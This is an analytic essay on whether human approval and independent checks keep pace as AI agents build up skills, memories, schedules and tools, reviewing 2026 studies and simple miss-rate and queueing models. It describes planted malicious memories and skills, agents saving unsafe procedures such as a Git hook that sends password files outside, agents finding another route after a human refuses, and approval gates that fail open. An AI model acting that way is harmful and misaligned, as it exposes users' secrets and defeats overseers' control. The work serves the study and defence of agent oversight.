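# Do Human Gates and Independent Checks Scale as AI Agents Accumulate Tools, Artifacts and External Effects?

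## What builds up in an agent system, and what is meant to check it

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. For example, it reads a file, runs a command and uses the result to decide what to do next. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, but the software around it increasingly saves procedures that worked, scripts, notes on past decisions and scheduled jobs. A later session starts with all of these in place.

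Such a system usually has two safeguards against harm. Either a person approves what the agent is about to do, or someone or something other than the agent verifies the result. It is an open question whether these safeguards still work once an agent has hundreds of saved procedures and takes thousands of actions a day.

### The parts of an agent system

The harness is the software around the model that turns the model's requests into actions and stores the system's state. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its working context, the control loop, the interface for acting, the store of state and artifacts, and a layer for verification and governance. State and artifacts build up in the store, and the verification and governance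 layer is meant to check them.

Suppose a wholesaler gives its agent ten tools in January. A tool is an operation the harness lets the agent call. These tools let it read and write files, run shell commands, search the web, query the order database, read and send mail, edit calendars, post to the company chat and issue refunds. In February the agent is asked to match supplier invoices against deliveries. It takes fifty steps and makes a few mistakes, then saves what worked as a skill, a stored procedure it can find and follow next time. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by noting that a tool does the same thing at every call but doesn't determine when it is called, while a skill influences that decision.

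*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format for skills. Each skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. At the start of a session, the agent loads only the name and description, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments), and it opens the rest when a task seems to fit. Keeping one more skill therefore adds very little to what the agent loads at the start.

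In March a manager wants the invoices matched every Monday, so the agent creates a scheduled task. In May it sets up a helper agent to answer routine questions from suppliers. By December the company's environment holds 400 skills, 60 scheduled tasks and a dozen helpers. The environment is the harness and all the tools, artifacts, permissions and agents that persist in it. The company has switched to a newer model twice since March, and each new model inherited everything that had built up.

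An artifact is anything the agent produces that outlasts the session, including skills, scripts, memories and ordinary spreadsheets. An external effect is a change outside the system the company controls, such as an email to a supplier, which the company can't take back by deleting its own files. Self-extension is narrower than either and means that an agent adds tools, skills or agents to its own environment, as the wholesaler's agent did with the invoice skill and the supplier helper. Some designs restrict self-extension. In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent never writes skills directly, and the user must confirm any change to their profile that goes beyond what they have explicitly stated before it is made.

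### How large the collections are

Four hundred skills would be a lot for one company's agent today. In Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index*, which covers only Salesforce customers, the average agent went from two skills at the start of 2025 to six. Actions per account grew much faster, by 31% a month over fifteen months, which compounds to more than fiftyfold.

No technical limit keeps the number at six, though. Devarajan's group built a harness that saves what it learns without waiting for a user to ask. A single task added between 7.6 and 30.8 lasting capabilities on average, but fewer than two once the store already held what the task needed. The group also reports figures for a store of about 1,150 learned tools. A company can also install skills that others have written. According to *@skills* (2026), Amazon's cloud division published 138 official skills and Google published 92,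 so a customer of both who installed everything would have 230.

The public collections are far larger. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 15,082 skills on one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 on the same marketplace a month later. Its March 2026 count of 238,180 covers three platforms plus the code-hosting site GitHub, so it is not comparable with the earlier two. Dawei Zhang's *Skills-2M* (2026), an index of GitHub from July 2026, lists 2,119,830 skills, but nobody has checked their quality. In a smaller crawl of 138,133 files, with exact copies removed, Zhang and colleagues found explicit marks of AI authorship on at least 14.4%. Growth is also uneven. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, nearly doubled from 33,399 to 65,175 entries in 91 days but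 had reached only 68,096 by mid-July.

The common standard for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer publishes a "server" that offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can call them. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from servers on 17 marketplaces and sorted them into 58,915 distinct capabilities; eighteen of the tools only send mail through Gmail. The official registry is much smaller, with 21,643 servers in August 2026 according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). Of 400 servers picked at random from one common type in the registry, only 48.8% completed the opening handshake (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026). The raw totals overstate what an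 agent could use, probably by a wide margin, but even a much smaller total would be more than any one person could read.

### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it knows how to do, and its authority is what it may reach or change. By December the wholesaler's agent can do hundreds of things it could not do in January, with the same ten tools and no new passwords. If the finance director then raises its refund limit from €50 to €5,000, its authority grows but its capability does not, and one refund can do a hundred times as much damage.

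Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, insist on separating a model's capability from its permission to act because discussions of "more autonomous" agents tend to blur the two. A weak model may hold broad credentials, while a strong one may have no permission to act. They also warn against treating everything that persists across sessions, such as learned skills and permissions, as the same kind of thing.

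The two interact. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials. Installing such a skill gives the agent's session no new privileges, but the skill uses the existing ones, and keeps using them, without a confirmation for each action. (Pandey's group uses "authority" for this standing to direct the agent, which differs from the sense above.) The wholesaler's agent could run shell commands from the first day but ran hardly any for most of January. A company that reviews only changes in permissions would have seen no change all year.

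### Gates, checkers and the place of the human reviewer

A gate is a point where an action or change must wait until a person or program allows it. A checker is a program, model or person that judges whether an action or artifact meets a requirement. One component often does both jobs, so the two are easy to confuse. An auditor who reads last month's logs is a checker but not a gate, because the logged actions have already happened. When an employee clicks "approve" without reading the request, the action has passed through a gate without being checked.

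*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines two error rates for checkers, the programs that approve actions on a user's behalf. Each task fixes a set of things the agent may modify, and an action that names a target outside the set is out of scope. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions the checker approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions it blocks. The two rates need to be read together, since a checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Both rates concern permission rather than harm, and an agent can wreck a database it was allowed to modify. For the wider question of whether gates and checks scale, the miss rate is the share of dangerous items, however one defines danger, that a gate or checker lets through.

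Human review can come before or after an agent acts. In a permission prompt, the user allows or denies a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes review afterwards. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, teams have agents that work unattended, in Nuro's case overnight, and hand finished code changes to engineers for review. This suits code, because a change can wait for a decision before it goes live, but it doesn't suit refunds, which have already been issued by the time anyone reviews them.

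The remaining place is escalation, where an automated checker handles ordinary cases and a person sees only those it refers to them. In auto mode, which became the default for several plans of Anthropic's coding agent in August 2026, a classifier judges the agent's tool calls. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Escalation saves a great deal of human time, but the reviewer never sees what the checker missed, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer cannot lower the checker's miss rate.

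### Three meanings of "scale"

People who ask whether oversight scales may have any of three things in mind.

One is throughput, or whether the gate can keep up. Suppose the wholesaler's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to review each. Reviewing them all would take nearly 28 hours a day, and ten times the volume would require about 35 people working eight-hour shifts. A program could keep up with either volume.

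Another is whether the miss rate holds steady as volume grows. Here a simple formula helps:

expected misses = N × p × m

If an agent system takes N actions a day, a share p of them are dangerous, and checks miss a share m of the dangerous ones, then N × p × m dangerous actions get through each day. With N = 10,000, p = 0.1% and m = 11%, ten dangerous actions come up each day and about 1.1 get through, or some 400 a year. If p and m stay the same, misses grow in proportion to activity, so at ten times the volume 11 get through each day. Keeping misses at 1.1 a day would require m to fall tenfold, to 1.1%.

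The value of p is an assumption. The value of m, 11%, comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each and ran the same commands through its classifier, which blocked 937. Blatant commands in a staged setting may be easier to catch than whatever goes wrong at a wholesaler, so the 11% is only an illustration. The formula also gives only an average, which is the same whether misses arrive singly or in clumps. A scheduled task that repeats one mistake could produce no misses for two weeks and then fifteen in one night.

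False blocks link this sense of scale to throughput because they add to the cases people must review. If the false-block rate is 1% and every block goes to a person, 10,000 actions a day give the reviewer about 109 cases, of which only nine are dangerous. At 100,000 actions a day, the reviewer gets nearly 1,100 cases, with the same proportion dangerous. Making the checker stricter lowers m but lengthens the queue.

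The last sense is coverage of combinations. Ten tools make 45 pairs, while four hundred skills make 79,800 pairs and more than ten million triples. Most of these combinations will never be used in the same task, and most that are will be harmless, but a process that approves skills one at a time checks none of them. The formula omits combinations because it counts actions one by one.

### The argument that the safeguards will fail

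The pessimistic case rests on four premises.

1. Capability persists and multiplies. What one session leaves behind, later sessions use and build on.
2. Human attention does not grow with it.
3. Automated checkers fail together, so that adding more of them helps less than it seems to.
4. Danger lies in combinations that no single check sees.

If all four premises hold, the number of dangerous actions that get through rises as capabilities accumulate, and adding reviewers or checkers will not reduce it. The first premise raises N in the formula, because every scheduled task and helper agent acts without being asked. Under the second, people cannot lower m enough to compensate. Anthropic found that its testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

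The third matters more than it appears to, because the benefit of adding a second checker depends on independence, the degree to which one checker's errors are unrelated to another's. If two checkers in a row each have a miss rate of 11% and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same action only 1.2% of the time. That is close to the tenfold improvement needed to offset ten times the volume. If they miss the same actions, the combined miss rate stays at 11%.

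The fourth premise concerns danger that p does not include. Say one of the wholesaler's skills exports customer records to a shared folder, and another publishes that folder's contents for suppliers. Each skill is fine on its own, but together they give suppliers the customer records. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses such cases by recording what each skill takes in, what it puts out and who can see the output.

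The worry has some general support. Zhu and Cai conclude from the literature up to August 2026 that the evidence that agents are gaining more ways to act is stronger than the evidence for authorisation, recovery or independent verification. Their critical review covers selected work, and they say it does not measure a field-wide trend. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 recorded changes and found that skill authors mostly add and refine instructions, giving little attention to steps for verifying results or recovering from failure. Most of those skills rarely changed, however, which does not fit well with the idea that capabilities constantly produce new ones.

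The opposing view accepts the second premise but denies that it is fatal. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness built at Amazon, divides an agent's work among the human, the model and ordinary code, and argues that only the human's attention fails to scale. It proposes taking the human out of most decisions. Checking can then grow with computation, because a program that examines one action can examine a million. The agent's authority can also stay fixed while its capability grows, however many new tools it writes, as long as none of them can reach anything the agent could not reach before.

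On this view, misses still happen, but within limits that someone set in advance. Humans still review actions that the system can neither undo nor confine beforehand. How well this works for the wholesaler depends on how many of its 10,000 daily actions are of that kind, and on whether that number also grows tenfold when the total volume does.

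## How one session's work becomes a later session's capability

The pessimistic argument assumes that capability persists and multiplies. Persistence is easy to confirm, because harnesses now save what an agent learned and load it in later sessions. It is harder to establish how much harm also carries over and how fast it accumulates. Most experiments on these questions are from 2026.

### Write, store, retrieve, follow

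A procedure goes through four steps before it affects a later task. Two Nous Research manual pages, *Skills System* and *Curator*, show these steps in the company's Hermes Agent.

About every ten turns, Hermes starts a background copy of the agent, which reviews the recent work and either writes a procedure, called a skill, or amends an existing one. A user can also ask for a skill directly. The harness saves the skill as a SKILL.md file that remains after the session ends. In a later task, the agent retrieves the skill if its description seems to fit, and follows it.

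An optional setting makes the background edits wait for approval. Without it, they go straight into the library, and the background review may rewrite skills that the user wrote by hand. If the wholesaler's agent misread one supplier's delivery notes in February and nobody noticed, the review could write the misreading into the invoice skill as the recommended method, and the agent would then repeat it every Monday.

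### Five kinds of persistence

Agents carry more than skills from one session to the next. OpenClaw keeps most of its lasting state in text files, which *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) sorts into capability (skills), identity (the agent's description of itself, its owner and its rules) and knowledge (memory). The harness loads these files in every session, and the agent can edit them. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists another file, HEARTBEAT.md, which defines tasks for the agent to run in the background. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, treats schedules, permissions and credentials as separate kinds of state, each with its own failure modes.

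| What persists | Typical form | Effect on a later session | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes on facts and preferences | Supplies information | An old fact overrides new evidence |
| Skill | Instructions, often with scripts | Supplies a procedure | The procedure no longer fits the situation |
| Self-description | Files on character, values and rules | Shapes every decision | One edit changes behaviour everywhere |
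| Schedule | A list of timed or background tasks | Starts work that nobody requested that day | A task runs after its reason has lapsed |
| Permission | Access tokens, roles, recorded consent | Sets what the agent may reach | Access outlasts the consent behind it |

Only a permission gives an agent more authority, but a skill can bypass the model's judgement because its scripts may run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them.

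Wang's group measured how often malicious content in an agent's files leads it to act harmfully. They ran OpenClaw on a real machine with live Gmail and Stripe accounts, planted malicious content in one kind of file, and then tried to trigger the harmful action with a later prompt, usually in a new session. Averaged over four models, the agent carried out the action in 24.6% of cases with clean files, 64.3% with a doctored self-description, 68.3% with a malicious skill and 74.4% with a false memory.

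The group also tried telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or self-description. The success rate of planting attempts fell from 87% to 5%, but mainly because the rule blocked nearly all updates, including legitimate ones, whose success rate fell from 100% to about 6%.

### Unsafe procedures that the agent saves itself

In those tests, an attacker planted the bad content. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent would produce unsafe skills from its own experience and later cause harm by following them. The paper calls this skill misevolution.

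In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control system Git. The hook is to send local environment files, which often hold passwords, to an outside address described as a "team" address. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard convention, and the agent makes it a skill. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends the environment file to the outside address, although the same request would be harmless without the skill.

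The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. In the first 18 tasks of each episode, groups of three malicious tasks alternate with groups of three related benign ones, and the agent's skill library is updated after each group. The last three tasks are benign and run in a new session. Every task starts in a fresh container with a fresh conversation, so only the skill library can carry anything from one task to the next.

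Mao's group ran four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with each of five published methods for learning skills. They also ran Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. Among the methods, SkillsVote learns only from successful tasks, EvoSkill only from failed ones, and AutoSkill from both.

The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. It retrieved one during the new session in 19 of them and caused harm there in 15 (14 according to a second AI judge). The decline from 21 to 15 shows that an unsafe skill has no effect until the agent retrieves it for a later task. Agents that learned no skills caused almost no harm in the new session. Replacing the malicious tasks with benign ones cut average harm from 13.1% of new-session tasks to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the agent's experience with malicious tasks.

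The 15 cases differ widely. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent, while SkillsVote on OpenClaw did so in 2.7% (two of 75).

A few malicious tasks are enough to start the process. In a further experiment with two of the combinations, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. These levels are less reliable than the trend, because Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm in 16.0% of new-session tasks in the main comparison but 34.7% in this experiment, even though the number and order of malicious tasks were the same.

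*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) reports a similar carry-over from skills that an attacker inserted. The rate of harmful responses from an AutoSkill agent rose from 6.5% to 19.2%. Another agent, ExpeL, also became less useful, as its rate of explicit refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%.

None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary company's agent would go wrong. Half of the learning tasks in Mao's benchmark were malicious, and the group built the episodes around patterns that had already produced unsafe skills in a trial run. Every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which also wrote the skills. "Claude Code" here means Anthropic's harness running another company's model, so the results don't show how Claude would behave. The choice of model can matter a lot. In Wang's tests, false memories worked 89.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.2% on Claude Opus 4.6.

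### Checking skills when the agent writes and reuses them

Mao's group also built a remedy, SafeEvolve, which works with any of the learning methods. When the agent proposes a skill, a critic model reads the skill and its history, assigns a risk score and marks unsafe passages. A second component may delete those passages or narrow an over-general rule, but may not add text. The repaired version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached, so the critic is a check on skills rather than a gate that can block them.

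SafeEvolve also intervenes when an agent reuses skills, ranking them by estimated usefulness minus risk. When a task ends in harm, it counts the harm against every skill the agent retrieved. The tested version retires a skill after two harmful uses or once the skill's risk reaches 0.6, and it keeps at most 32 skills active.

The group tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The share of new-session tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed fewer benign tasks in the new session, down from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tests each repair on a small set of benign tasks before accepting it. It recovered most of the lost completions, bringing the rate to 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

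Simpler defences came close to SafeEvolve's results. SecureClaw, which audits an OpenClaw installation and tightens its security by fixed rules, reduced harm to 4.7% while the agent completed 60.0% of its tasks. Each figure is based on 150 new-session tasks, of which seven were harmful with SecureClaw and six with SafeEvolve. A control that managed skills only by usefulness, with no safety information, reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary upkeep of the skill library.

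SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is in retrieval. Under SecureClaw, the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in 24.7% of tasks, and over hundreds of tasks those skills would have many more chances to do damage. But SafeEvolve depends on something recognising harm after it happens. In the experiment, an AI judge read the full record of each task, whereas at the wholesaler a wrong refund might go unnoticed for months.

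### Harmless skills and harmful requests

A reviewer could in principle catch the Git-hook skill by reading it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, studied skills in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong. They took procedures from successful benign work, gave them to agents built on five fairly small models, and tested the agents on three benchmarks with matched benign and harmful requests.

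The skills raised accuracy on benign tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also raised the unsafe action rate by 10.3 points. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules. In one example, a user asks a simulated household robot to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognises the danger and refuses. With a skill that gives general instructions for using appliances, it still recognises the danger but puts the phone in and turns the microwave on.

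In Zhang's study the harmful request came during the test, whereas in Mao's it came earlier and the final requests were innocent. The results are compatible. Skills from benign work rarely made Mao's agents do harm when nobody asked for it, but they made Zhang's agents more likely to act on a request they should have refused.

The increase in unsafe actions seems to come from the skills' relevance to the request. Agents had an average unsafe action rate of 43.1% with no skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills, and 53.4% with skills that matched the request. The extra text alone therefore does not explain the increase, and better retrieval makes a skill library more useful but also makes this problem worse. On one model, Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step section from each skill lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark.

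Refining the skills did not make the agent safer either. After 100 rounds of refinement using only feedback from benign tasks, benign performance had risen by a further 9.6 points and the unsafe action rate by a further 4.9. Checking each proposed action before it ran did make the agent safer. On Qwen3-30B, this lowered the unsafe action rate by 24 to 46 points. It also lowered benign accuracy by 5.8 points on average, but the agent was still more accurate than one without skills.

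*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from permission to let it influence a later action. That distinction fits these results. Approving the appliance instructions only allows them into the library. Whether the agent should apply them to a phone depends on the request, which nobody has seen when the skill is written.

### Restoring one file and leaving the rest

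Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that undoing a bad saved change works less well the longer the change has been in place, because other parts of the agent have adapted to it. Tallam divides an agent into five layers, none of which is specifically for skills: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its behaviour, its self-description, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights (the numbers inside the model).

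Each layer has a governance load, a score for how hard it is to oversee:

governance load = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour, r how easily someone can reverse a change, and o how easily someone can observe it. The constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the score finite when a layer is invisible.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
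| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes most often but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and restore the old version. Memory changes less often and scores about 25 times higher. Tallam chose these values as illustrations rather than measuring them, so the ranking is an assumption that the formula makes explicit.

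Tallam also ran an experiment. An agent started with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be decisive and brief, and let the agent build up memories from users who praised speed. Then Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. The share of the shift that survived is

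(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This very small test used one model family, five training prompts and five evaluation tasks, with a model from the same family as judge. It also had no comparison with an agent that kept the careful description throughout. The training prompts asked outright for speed and few caveats, and one told the agent to remember this for the team, so such an agent might have saved the same preferences and become almost as brief. We therefore can't tell from the 0.68 how much of the shift came from the edited description. The result does illustrate that restoring one file leaves the effects of the others in place.

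Few systems can undo any kind of change. Ding's group found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Hermes is better equipped than most because it logs changes to skills and can reverse a single edit. However, this restores only the files that the edit touched. Anything the agent wrote elsewhere while following the bad version of the skill remains.

### How many bad artifacts build up

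The expected-misses formula counts dangerous actions, each of which happens once. Bad artifacts remain after they are created, so the relevant number is how many exist at a given time.

Suppose an agent system adds *a* artifacts a day, a share *p* of them are unsafe, and checks miss a share *m* of the unsafe ones. (Both shares now refer to artifacts, where the earlier formula used them for actions.) Then *a* × *p* × *m* unsafe artifacts enter the environment each day. If the system also removes a share *d* of the stock every day, the number of unsafe artifacts *B* changes by

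daily change in B = a × p × m − d × B

The stock stops growing when additions equal removals, which gives a steady state of

B = a × p × m / d

If 20 new artifacts are created each day, 1% are unsafe and checks miss 10% of those, then 0.02 unsafe artifacts enter each day, or one every 50 days. If nothing is removed, 7.3 accumulate in a year, and the number keeps rising. Removing 2% of the stock each day holds the number of unsafe artifacts near 1.

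Reuse makes the difference larger. If the agent follows each unsafe artifact once a day, the 7.3 missed in the first year lead to about 1,300 unsafe uses, or about 320 if 2% of the unsafe artifacts are removed each day. If each miss were a single action, there would be only about seven unsafe actions in the year, which would be tolerable.

Removing artifacts at random shrinks the library but leaves the unsafe share at 0.1%. If 2% are removed each day, the library levels off at 1,000 artifacts, one of them unsafe. Without removal, it reaches 7,300 after a year, 7.3 of them unsafe. Lowering the share takes better checks on entry or removal that targets unsafe artifacts.

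By default, Hermes archives a skill that nobody has used for 30 days, unless a scheduled job refers to it. This rule covers only skills that Hermes's background review created or that a user has handed over. A sample status report in the manual lists 43 skills covered by the rule and 112 that are not. If unsafe skills were spread evenly across the two groups, and only those in the covered group were removed, at 2% a day, about 5.6 unsafe skills would remain after a year, compared with 1 if the same removal rate applied to both groups.

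A deeper limitation of removing skills for disuse is that harmful skills stay if the agent keeps using them. An unsafe skill that runs every Monday is never idle for 30 days, so it is never removed. SafeEvolve's rule is based on harm instead, with a limit of two harmful uses. In Mao's tests, 169 skills reached that limit, and the agent never retrieved any of them again. With the rule switched off, 150 skills reached the limit, and the agent retrieved 144 of them again.

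The formula also assumes that unsafe artifacts don't produce new ones. The claim that capability multiplies would matter most if they do. An agent may copy a step from one skill into another or merge two skills into one. If each unsafe artifact produces new unsafe ones at a rate *b* per day, the steady state becomes *a* × *p* × *m* / (*d* − *b*). With *d* at 2% and *b* at 1%, the stock of unsafe artifacts settles at 2 instead of 1, and if *b* reaches *d*, the stock keeps growing.

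None of these experiments measured *b*, but Mao's group found that mixing benign tasks into the same updates left harm almost unchanged. This suggests that an unsafe step can survive later revisions of a skill. If so, deleting the original would leave the copies behind. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair items derived from a bad one.

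## Human approval and the limits of attention

The formulas for dangerous actions and for unsafe artifacts both contain the miss rate, *m*. When the reviewer is a person, *m* varies with what they can see, how much time they have, and how many harmless requests they have just approved.

### When a human gate has real effect

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

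A clerk who approves the wholesaler's refunds has causal power if refusing a refund stops the payment. Knowledge covers information and competence, so the clerk must see the order behind the refund and know the trade well enough to spot a wrong one. Self-control includes having the time and attention to decide. Sterz's group gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The clerk must also want to catch bad refunds, which is harder if a manager counts approvals per hour.

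Human gates can fail in several ways, which need different repairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes mechanical gates, where software blocks an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, where a person looks at evidence and decides. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an agent was not allowed to make, and an audit then found ways around it. Some scripts failed open, meaning they continued when a required component was missing. The system could report an approval even though the action had bypassed the person. The fault was in the code, so more careful reviewers would not have helped.

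A gate that relies on a person's attention can fail even when the software works correctly, if the person approves without reading. The log shows an approval in this case too, so an auditor can't tell from it which kind of failure occurred.

Causal power can also be weaker than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the clerk rejects a refund, the agent might email the customer and promise the same money.

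Approval prompts also often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products are raw commands on a single line, like this one.

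### How many reviews one person can do

Suppose a careful review takes two minutes on average, so that one person can do 30 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and review times vary at random. The mean time from request to decision, in hours, is then

mean delay = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)

| Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean delay |
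|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |

Going from 24 requests to 29 increases the work by about a fifth but makes the delay six times as long. If every review took exactly two minutes, the delays would be shorter but would still rise steeply, from about 6 minutes at 24 requests to about 31 minutes at 29.

Above 30 requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing, so no average exists. At 36 an hour, 48 requests are left over after an eight-hour day. The reviewer can keep up only by skipping some or by spending no more than 100 seconds on each. If the reviewer does either, a manager who watches only the length of the queue will see nothing wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can be present long before a failure gets through.

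Reviewing all of the wholesaler's 10,000 daily actions at two minutes each would take 42 people working eight-hour days. If an automated checker escalates only some actions, 109 a day on the earlier assumptions, one person can review them in about 3.6 hours. At ten times the volume, the escalated cases would take 36 hours a day, or between four and five people.

The model assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets. But an agent that waits for an answer sends no requests in the meantime, so with a few such agents the result is idle time rather than a growing backlog. This seems to be what happens at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and it describes human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half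 their working week to read everything their agents produce.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the 80% as a share of delays. The Korean summary also reports that the share of "meta-work", managing agents rather than doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%.

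An idle agent does no harm, and Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But waiting for approval gives companies a reason to remove gates. Anthropic reports that its team and enterprise customers who let a classifier approve actions submit about 25% more code changes.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

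That figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode, which also describes the experiment behind the 11% miss rate cited earlier. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running anything dangerous.

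The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that the classifier let through. In the earlier formula, *m*, the share let through, was 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier. If ten dangerous actions a day reached the wholesaler's gate, a reviewer as accurate as these testers would let through between eight and nine.

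The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, known as approval fatigue, does not explain most of the misses, because testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who saw it after 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so the size of the decline is less certain than the overall 13.6%, which has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

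Anthropic was testing its own product and announcing that it would become the default. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it may have affected what Anthropic chose to compare. The article gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment, so we can't tell how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped along with the dangerous ones.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer at work would recognise the name of the company's main database and would suffer if it disappeared, so real users probably do better than 13.6%. But they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier, and the test was easier in one respect because its commands were plainly dangerous.

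Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, offers some evidence about people who did have something at stake. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight, of which twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

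Professional experience and real consequences evidently don't guarantee good review. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors. These officials were also judging single predictions about people, which is a different task from approving an agent's commands.

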